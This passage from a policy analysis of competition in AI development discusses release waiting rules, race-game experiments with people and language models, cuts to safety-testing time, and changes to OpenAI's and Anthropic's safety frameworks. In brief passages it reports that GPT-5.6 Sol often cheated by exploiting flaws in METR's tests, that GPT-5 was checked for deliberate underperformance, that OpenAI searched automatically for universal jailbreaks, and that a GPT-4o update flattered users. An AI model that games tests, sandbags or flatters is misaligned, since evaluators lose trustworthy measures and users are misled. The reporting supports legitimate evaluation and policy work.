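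Under the required wait, a firm declares its model finished, stops developing it, and may release it after a fixed period. The first firm to declare is also the first to release, and gets the larger market share. Qi claims that firms would respond to the wait by declaring earlier, by exactly its length. Without a rule, the leader spends 0.38 units of time on development and releases a product of quality 0.32. With a wait of 0.19, according to Qi, firms would declare at 0.19 and still release at 0.38, but quality would fall to 0.17. He concludes that any such wait is worse than no rule, and that governments should regulate quality rather than timing.

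His own equation contradicts this. A firm that declares at time a, under a wait of length Δ, earns

e^(−r(a + Δ)) × (1 − e^(−γa)) × its market share.

The wait multiplies these earnings by e^(−rΔ), whether the firm declares first or second. The factor cancels when a firm compares the two, so neither firm has a new reason to hurry, and the leader's date stays at 0.38. The quality stays at 0.32, the release comes 0.19 later, and each firm loses about 2 per cent of its earnings. Qi cancels the factor correctly in his appendix, but then writes mistakenly that the date moves forward by Δ.

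Qi's welfare figures also assume that both firms always release at the same moment, but in the basic game they would not do so without a rule. The last column below corrects both mistakes by keeping the declaration at 0.38 under the wait and letting the follower choose its own release date wherever no rule or commitment fixes one.

| Policy | First release, according to Qi | Social welfare, according to Qi | Social welfare, corrected |
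|---|---|---|---|
| Required wait of 0.19, model frozen | 0.38 | −1.144 | 0.056 |
| No rule | 0.38 | −0.587 | 0.057 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 | 0.407 |
| Binding commitments by both firms | 2.40 | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 | 0.705 |

The policies rank in the same order, but the wait is now almost harmless instead of disastrous. It also has no benefit, because nobody in this game learns anything while the model is frozen. Qi concedes that a review might be worthwhile if it filtered out bad models.

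A freeze does have a drawback, because the firm can't improve its model while it waits. If it had been free to keep working, it could have raised the quality to 0.44 by the time of release, at 0.58. Qi also sketches a version in which quality changes unpredictably. A freeze does more damage in that version, because a firm that gets bad news about its model during the wait can do nothing about it.

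The two best policies in the table, commitments and a minimum standard, have requirements that the table doesn't show. Someone has to enforce the commitments, because each firm could still earn 0.50 instead of 0.36 by breaking its commitment just before 2.40. A minimum standard requires a test of quality. If a harm takes 26 weeks of ordinary use to appear, the test would have to last at least 26 weeks, so the standard would also impose a wait.

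### What starts the clock

Qi expects a required wait to work if firms may continue development during it, delaying the release by the length of the wait and improving the product. This assumes that firms would still declare at 0.38. If declaring only requires filing a form, a firm can file at 0.19, keep working and release at 0.38 with the same product as before. The wait then changes nothing unless it is longer than the time firms would have spent on development.

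So it matters a great deal whether a firm can start the waiting period early without losing anything. A freeze makes a firm give up some quality if it declares early, which is why firms in the corrected game don't bring the declaration forward. The wait disappears without a freeze, because firms then lose nothing by declaring early.

The minimum quality standard that Qi favours also acts as a waiting rule. Quality in his game depends only on development time, so the standard forbids release until 2.64 units of time after development began. This works because no firm in the game can start development early. Regulators could hardly copy the rule directly, because developers train continuously and build each model on earlier ones, so nobody could say when work on a particular model began.

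The date of a developer's last public release is much easier to establish. Under a minimum interval between releases, a developer can start the interval early only by releasing its current model early, and it must then compete with that weaker model until the interval ends. It can work on the successor during that time. A developer that would otherwise release every 8 weeks gets 18 more weeks of development under a 26-week interval, along with 26 weeks of evidence from public use of the current model. Even if Qi's reasoning is correct, his objection to waiting periods therefore does not apply to this rule.

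Under a minimum interval, developers might still compete for better release dates. If one developer's interval ends in March and its rival's in May, the first has two months without a competing release. Common release dates would prevent this. In Qi's game, if neither firm may release before time 1, both release at that date and split the market equally. Each earns 0.29, compared with 0.21 without a rule, and the quality of the first product rises from 0.32 to 0.63. Even a common date much earlier than the ideal one would therefore benefit both the firms and the public.

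Developers could also evade a minimum interval by calling a new model an update, and the two are hard to distinguish. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, for example, was an update.

The waiting period could instead start once a set number of ordinary people, say 10,000, had started using the model. A developer in a hurry would have to recruit these people sooner, so it could not start the period without also starting to collect evidence. But it might then give them the model before the model was ready, which would move the rush to an earlier stage.

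### How much of the hurry comes from competition

A common rule can remove only the hurry that competition causes. Gan estimates how much hurry that is, using his game about how laboratories use computing power. The game covers the period between the first model that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. It has three laboratories, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys the business of all three. Gan takes his main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

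Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period, before a laboratory will accept it. If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25 per cent would make up for receiving the profits a month later. A laboratory that chooses for itself requires a reduction of 8.3 per cent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points again make up for the later profits. Another 0.50 arise because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, since two thirds of the loss would fall on its rivals. The remaining 7.5 come from competition, because arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of leading the market.

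Gan infers the figure of 7.5 rather than measuring it. He assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on research and calculates that they would do so only if they demanded 8.3 per cent. He then attributes to the contest whatever the other two motives do not explain. This implies that a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, which seems plausible, but Gan does not test it against data from any market.

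| | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One laboratory adopts the pace of the common rule | 0.06% (its rivals: 35%) | not given | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No contest, each laboratory chooses its own pace | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
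| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three laboratories restrains itself, the reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what it would be if the same restraint bound all three. That reduction is still substantial, but the laboratory has to almost stop its research to achieve it, and a delay of only a year by all three reduces risk more.

The share of the danger attributed to competition depends on which motive Gan removes first. Removing competition eliminates 91 per cent of the difference between racing and the common rule if he does it first, but only 39 per cent if he first makes each laboratory count all of the danger it creates. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. The average of the two results is 65 per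 cent, and it falls to 44 per cent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. If that probability is below about 12 per cent, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no level of competition reproduces the speed that Gan assumes.

Delay reduces the danger in this model only because safety researchers learn something in the extra months. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down. Requiring every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent would lower the probability of catastrophe only to 54 per cent, because the laboratories would respond by racing harder. The White House Accord of September 2026 does not slow them either, because it sets no limit on speed.

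Gan finds one substitute for a common rule. If every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave much out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Gan's results concern the speed of research, which a minimum interval between releases would not necessarily change. A developer could release twice a year and still race in private. Common release dates remove much of the reason to hurry if the main benefit comes from being first with today's best chatbot, but they may remove very little if the reward goes to whoever first builds a system that outperforms human scientists.

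### A head start for defenders

The first users of a model can sometimes use the wait before its public release to protect everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines the staged release of a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. The developer can release it to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders first and to the public, including attackers, some weeks later.

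Defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which takes about nine weeks to reach all users. An attacker needs only to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses it. Attackers can also work backwards from a published patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model makes success more likely. For Claude Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of success at 31 per cent for finding a flaw, 31 for writing a patch, 37 for testing it and 26 for writing an exploit.

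The average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by its weekly chance of success. If both sides have Mythos and work on a single flaw, the attacker is ready after about 7 weeks on average, and the defender ships a patch after about 10. An attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs about 12 weeks on average, so a defender with early access to Mythos typically finishes first.

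Better models do not help defenders much when both sides get them at once. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos, the frequency of attacks in the simulation rises from 0.27 to 0.34 per round, and the defenders' losses barely change. With two flaws, the developer's best choice is to give defenders Mythos 24 weeks before everyone else, which brings the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. For the three earlier model changes that Landolt and colleagues studied, the typical best window with one flaw ranged from 11 to 25 weeks. When they varied their estimates of the models' abilities at random, some early access remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of cases.

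The lengths of these windows are much less certain than the case for having one. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what a week's delay costs a developer, so they set it at a twentieth of the damage that one attack does to unprotected users. Five security experts, all simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated the chances of success from published test results. But the case for having a window has some practical support. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public release.

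The model also includes only one developer, whereas real attackers can use any available AI model. If the best open-weight models stay about four months behind, attackers might have an equivalent of Mythos about seven weeks before a 168-day window closed, but only after a 12-week window had ended. Rivals' closed models could catch up sooner, and whether they helped attackers would depend on their developers' safeguards. A developer can therefore give defenders a short head start alone, but the longer one would require its rivals to hold back as well.

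## Experiments in which people and AI models choose between safety and speed

The firms in these economic models choose the best response to a rival. People may not, so researchers have paid volunteers to play a game based on a simplified AI race. They have since given the same game to language models.

### The rules and the temptation

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company racing a competitor to "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The players were about 28 years old on average, and 44 per cent were from South Africa.

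In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. A Safe move takes the company forward 1 step, and an Unsafe move takes it 1.5. Each player also earns some units, worth 2p each:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, so it averages nine rounds. Whoever has taken more steps by the end wins 100 units (£2), and tied players get 50 each.

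A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the round earnings. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who played Unsafe half the time has a 30 per cent chance of a setback. Tied players face the same risk, but a loser faces none and keeps the round earnings.

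Suppose the maximum risk is 60 per cent and companies A and B both play Safe in round 1. Each earns 1 unit and moves 1 step. In round 2, A plays Unsafe and B plays Safe, so A earns 2.4 units and reaches 2.5 steps, while B earns 0.6 and reaches 2. If both play Safe from then on and the race ends after round 5, A wins by half a step and has 106.4 units. Because one of A's five moves was Unsafe, A has a 12 per cent chance of losing all its units, which reduces its average payoff to 93.6. B gets 4.6. If A had played Safe throughout, the two would have tied and each would have received 55 units with no risk of losing them. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, A would do better on average by playing Unsafe once, with an average payoff of 87.2.

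If B responds in round 3 by playing Unsafe while A plays Safe, they are level again at 3.5 steps. If both then play Safe to the end, each can expect 49.3 units. That is more than ten times what B would get by staying behind, but less than the 55 each could have expected if neither had played Unsafe. A can foresee B's response, which is a reason for A to play Unsafe again in round 3.

### How people played

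The level of risk should matter a lot in this game. In a race of average length, two players who always play Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always play Unsafe can expect 61 each at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. When Fernández Domingos and Han simulated players who copy whichever strategy earns more, Unsafe play almost disappeared at the highest risk.

Human players changed their choices little as the maximum risk rose. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they did not. Players' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

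The higher rate at 10 per cent is weak evidence that risk matters. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of players in the group at 60 per cent. Once they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in rates was no longer statistically significant.

When the data didn't support their main predictions, the researchers looked for other patterns and found the one that gave the paper its title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, being a step behind would raise the chance to 57 per cent. A step is a large gap, because a player must make two more Unsafe moves than the rival to gain it.

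This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. The estimate also changes direction after players chose Unsafe themselves: those further ahead were then more likely to choose Unsafe again. Because players chose Unsafe more often than Safe, the pattern in the title probably applies to fewer than half of their decisions.

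The rules may also explain part of the effect. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up earns more by playing Unsafe and risks nothing. Such a player has a reason to choose Unsafe even without fear of falling behind.

People reacted more strongly to what the rival had just done. When a player had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by 1.8, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. This is about twice the effect of being a whole step behind. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, the figure falls to 1.3 and is not quite statistically significant. A rival's latest move may therefore matter less than how the race has gone overall.

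This copying is mildly encouraging for a developer thinking of waiting, because people also tended to respond to Safe with Safe. The mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on such responses. But players in the experiment saw each other's moves after every round, which rival developers often cannot do.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone.

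### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han also took part in the follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). Seven language models played against copies of themselves, with 60 runs collected from each. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

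The next table shows the rate of Unsafe play at each maximum risk, for people and for the five models with published figures. The rates for people exclude the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
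| 90% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models responded to risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 responded even more strongly, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

GPT-5.4-nano resembles people on these averages but not in individual races. Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds played by people and models with eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's runs fitted none of them and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three of them.

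The models also differed in how they reacted to a rival. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight in the predictions for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the companies carried 44 per cent. The program predicted people's moves only slightly better than chance, so even the strongest of these influences explains little of what people did.

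It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a full test of understanding only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected earnings only 17 per cent. Retelling the same game as a different story changed its rate of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points.

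Instructions had an even larger effect. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model's choices in this game are therefore poor evidence of any settled attitude to safety, and even poorer evidence of what a company's managers would do.

### More companies, and the effect of a lead

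Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies.

These races differed in earnings as well as in the number of rivals. If everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 unit a round with two companies, a third of a unit with three and nothing with four. With five, each loses 0.2. As in Qi's game, the effect of adding a company depends partly on how the designer divides the earnings.

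In the larger races, the difference in caution between leaders and players in last place varied with the model and its instructions. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when in last place. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were closer, at 84 and 87 per cent. But when Pham and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to be risk-loving, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when in last place (50 per cent).

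The researchers suspect this reversal arises because Unsafe moves create leads, so players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front. Human winners had also played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The researchers' way of counting leaders may distort the comparison in the other direction, because a company tied for first counts as a leader. If everyone has played Safe, every company is a leader, which lowers the leaders' rate of Unsafe play.

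Researchers could separate cause from effect by giving one player, chosen at random, a head start of a step or two. Neither study did this, so both show only how a lead correlates with Unsafe play.

### Harm to users, late harm and agreements

Nobody outside the race can be hurt in this game, and a loser's Unsafe moves do no damage. People may behave differently when others are at risk. In another type of game, a whole group loses money unless its members together contribute enough to prevent a disaster. According to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), the human groups that do succeed mostly do so when the risk is high. But these players would share the loss, whereas a developer may escape it.

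The game also leaves out the delay in detecting harm. Each player's exact risk appears on the screen in every round, and any setback comes before the player is paid, so nobody can profit from a harm that is discovered late. Playing Safe only slows the company down and gives players no new information about the danger, so they cannot use it as an observation period.

An experiment with customers is more relevant to the problem of harm that appears late. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. Some parents would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answer. Parents offered over 60 per cent more if 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20 per cent did.

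About half of these parents had also read that students with unrestricted access to AI for a semester later scored nearly 20 per cent worse on a reasoning test taken without AI. The warning changed their beliefs about AI's effect on such skills from positive to negative, but hardly changed what they would pay. If other customers are like these parents, a developer that waits can't rely on news of harm that a rival's product causes slowly to attract them. The warning reduced demand somewhat more in a second experiment, which did not mention AI's short-term benefits.

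The same warning raised the share of parents who would prefer that no student could use AI from 44 to 57 per cent. People may therefore support a common rule while refusing to hold back alone, although these parents were only answering a survey and did not have to give anything up.

Players in the race could not make binding agreements. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the project behind the human experiment, aims to study safety agreements, penalties and rewards, but the published game includes none of them. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI, involves four or more governments or companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports the lessons that three of the game's senior facilitators drew from running it, but does not tally players' choices.

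The volunteers also decided alone, with up to two minutes for each move and a prize of £2. A chief executive has to answer to a board and investors, for lost revenue after delaying a model and possibly for a lawsuit after releasing one too early. The experiments don't show which concern would affect the decision more.

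## How competition has changed testing time and safety promises

A developer in a hurry may spend less time testing its models and may loosen its published rules on when it would hold a model back. OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time in 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened their rules. Both companies cite competition as a reason for the rule changes, but the evidence that it shortened OpenAI's testing comes from anonymous sources.

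### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models for dangers. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in March 2023, but testers had only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some testers had less than a week, and one current tester called the haste "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

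METR, an outside evaluator, also tested o3 "in a relatively short time," according to a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It used only simple scaffolds, the programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and expected that more effort would have brought out better performance. A hurried test can therefore underestimate a model's capabilities, including dangerous ones.

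The contrast with GPT-4 is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, in August 2022, seven months before the release. It then had to train the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so testers were probably working on a model that was still changing for much of the six months.

| OpenAI model | Documented time | What the time covers |
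|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Six months | The whole testing period, including further training |
| o1 (2024) | About ten days | METR's access |
| o3 (April 2025) | Days, sometimes less than a week | The time individual testers had, according to anonymous sources |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Four weeks | METR's access before release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | "Multiple weeks" | OpenAI's own attempts to break its safeguards |

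The only roughly comparable figures are for METR's access to o1 and GPT-5. METR had GPT-5 for four weeks before its release, nearly three times as long as it had o1. METR (2026) lists the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI let it use, but does not say how long it had them. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered that model to a small group of partners, and it kept testing during the preview. OpenAI describes the evaluation before general release as its "most extensive" yet, but does not say how many days it took.

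If the Financial Times' sources are right, OpenAI spent much less time testing o3 than GPT-4, but there is no good evidence that testing times have kept falling since. One company's figures also can't establish an industry trend, and other developers' figures can be even harder to interpret. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions by then, so the gap between training and release could have been anywhere from two to nine months, depending on which he meant.

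### What a week of testing is worth

Faster tools let a developer fit more testing into a day. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably bypass GPT-5.6's safeguards. Such a search would take about 29 days on 1,000 chips, or three days on 10,000. A short testing period in 2026 could therefore include many more attempts to get around a model's safeguards than a long one did in 2023.

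Access matters as well as time. During its four weeks with GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes this evaluation as "a big step forward".

METR's main difficulty in testing GPT-5.6 Sol was that the model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither number robust. Extra weeks of access would not have settled how to count attempts that involved cheating.

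OpenAI also has an explanation for quick testing that doesn't involve rivals. According to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let the company improve its models with less training than before, so it releases them more often and relies on automated tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper investigations. A small revision may well need less testing than a new model, but OpenAI chooses how often to release in a market where its rivals do so every few weeks.

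Anthropic found that its own safety schedule could make tests worse by requiring them too often. Its policy originally required a comprehensive assessment every three months, and one round finished three days late because the teams wanted better results. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", as Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do.

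A developer can hold each model for longer before release and still release models just as often. If OpenAI held every model for six months but still finished one every 58 days, it would have about three models waiting at any time and would release as often as it does now. But each model would be six months old at release, and less advanced than the newest model from any rival that had progressed at the same pace and released its models as soon as they were finished.

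Testers would miss most harms that develop slowly even if developers held a model back for six months, so shorter testing mainly gives testers fewer chances to find dangers they can provoke, such as a model helping with a cyberattack.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report and one day before it released o3. The framework covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

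OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company "may adjust" these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, the company would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

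This exception lets OpenAI loosen its requirements only after a rival has released something dangerous, not merely because it expects one to. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and the one about overall risk may be easy to meet, because a second dangerous model may add little risk once a similar one is on the market. A single careless release could therefore justify several others. If every developer had such a clause, developers' safeguards could end up only slightly stronger than those of the least careful one. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time.

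Under its safety framework, OpenAI must halt further development if it has a Critical model, until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. In August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was also rewriting the framework.

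No replacement seems to have appeared by 18 November 2026, so the exception for rivals apparently still stands. OpenAI described its newer practices that day in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before each new stage of development and use, and the company acknowledges that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases". GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, compared with OpenAI's median of 58, but a single interval is weak evidence of a slowdown. There is also some doubt about who does this work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

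### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone

Anthropic once had a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a 2023 public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The commitment applied whatever other developers did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that rule in February 2026. It lists the measures the company expects to take regardless of what its rivals do, and separately recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

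Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

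Even if a lone pause achieves little, it does not necessarily do harm. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three laboratories still reduces the risk substantially, but the model assumes that all three are equally careful. A lone pause could backfire if the developers that pulled ahead were much less careful than the one that paused, or if the pause prevented safety research that would have protected people from every developer's models. Both are possible. Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers.

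The new policy still commits the company to delay in some circumstances, mostly involving "highly capable" models, which are more advanced than those that are only dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies the term to models that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The term also applies if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is the probable cause.

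| Situation | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May loosen its requirements, subject to its four conditions |
| Anthropic: it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
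| Anthropic: all rivals with highly capable models can argue strongly that they are safe | Must delay until its own models are at least as safe |
| Anthropic: a rival has a clearly better safeguard that would cost no more to copy | Must try to match it, but need not delay |
| Anthropic: a close race with at least one careless rival | No commitment to delay |

The last row describes the race that people worry about most. Anthropic has promised to wait if it is far enough ahead, and in Qi's game a firm with a real lead can wait without losing anything. It has also promised to be careful if all its rivals are, which resembles the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if two developers each promised to wait only after the other had proved itself safe, their promises might never require either of them to wait. Anthropic's promises also apply only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence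 about its rivals, which keep much of their work secret.

OpenAI therefore has a general rule with an exception for when rivals are careless, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only if its rivals are careful or far behind. If Anthropic goes ahead in a close race partly because other developers already pose similar risks, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If this is a major reason for going ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve.

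In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. By July its policy contained a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where it had made no commitment. A rival deciding whether to hold back can't rely on such a statement.

### The dispute over the pledge

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, sees the change as part of a wider failure. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, and he considers Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. He also blames the companies for the race, which he thinks might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

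Defenders of the change also make an argument that doesn't depend on rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic could face very expensive safeguards or even a pause if it found that a model had crossed a danger threshold. This gave it a reason not to find that one had, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. That incentive could affect the findings because they involve a lot of judgement. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later. This timing could support the defenders' argument, or it could suggest that Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to require those safeguards or a pause.

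Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Version 3.0, also denies that Anthropic had ever bound itself completely. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people easily came to see the policy as a promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Some readers remain unconvinced. In the comments, one quotes an earlier description of such commitments, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and finds it odd to read into it an exception for cases where other groups don't delay.

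If Karnofsky is right, the public lost less protection in February 2026 than critics think, but only because Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. In Qi's game, one firm's promise to wait can end the race if its rival believes the promise. Anthropic withdrew its promise before the situation it feared had arisen, which will probably make such promises from any developer harder to believe.

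Plans to sell shares to the public may also push developers to release sooner. According to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in September 2026 to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, and they needed steadily better models to justify those valuations. A company in that position would want to release soon even without a close competitor.

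### Slow harms fall outside these promises

Dependence on a chatbot would not trigger any of these commitments. OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. One is that the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another is that it must be "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm that builds up over months and that users can recover from does not qualify, however many people it affects. The exception for rivals doesn't change how OpenAI handles such harms, because the framework sets no requirements for them that OpenAI could loosen.

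In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It now handles persuasion through rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A separate document, written to meet regulatory obligations, covers harmful manipulation and OpenAI's response to incidents. Anthropic likewise limits its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophic risks and addresses other harms through its usage rules and research on social effects.

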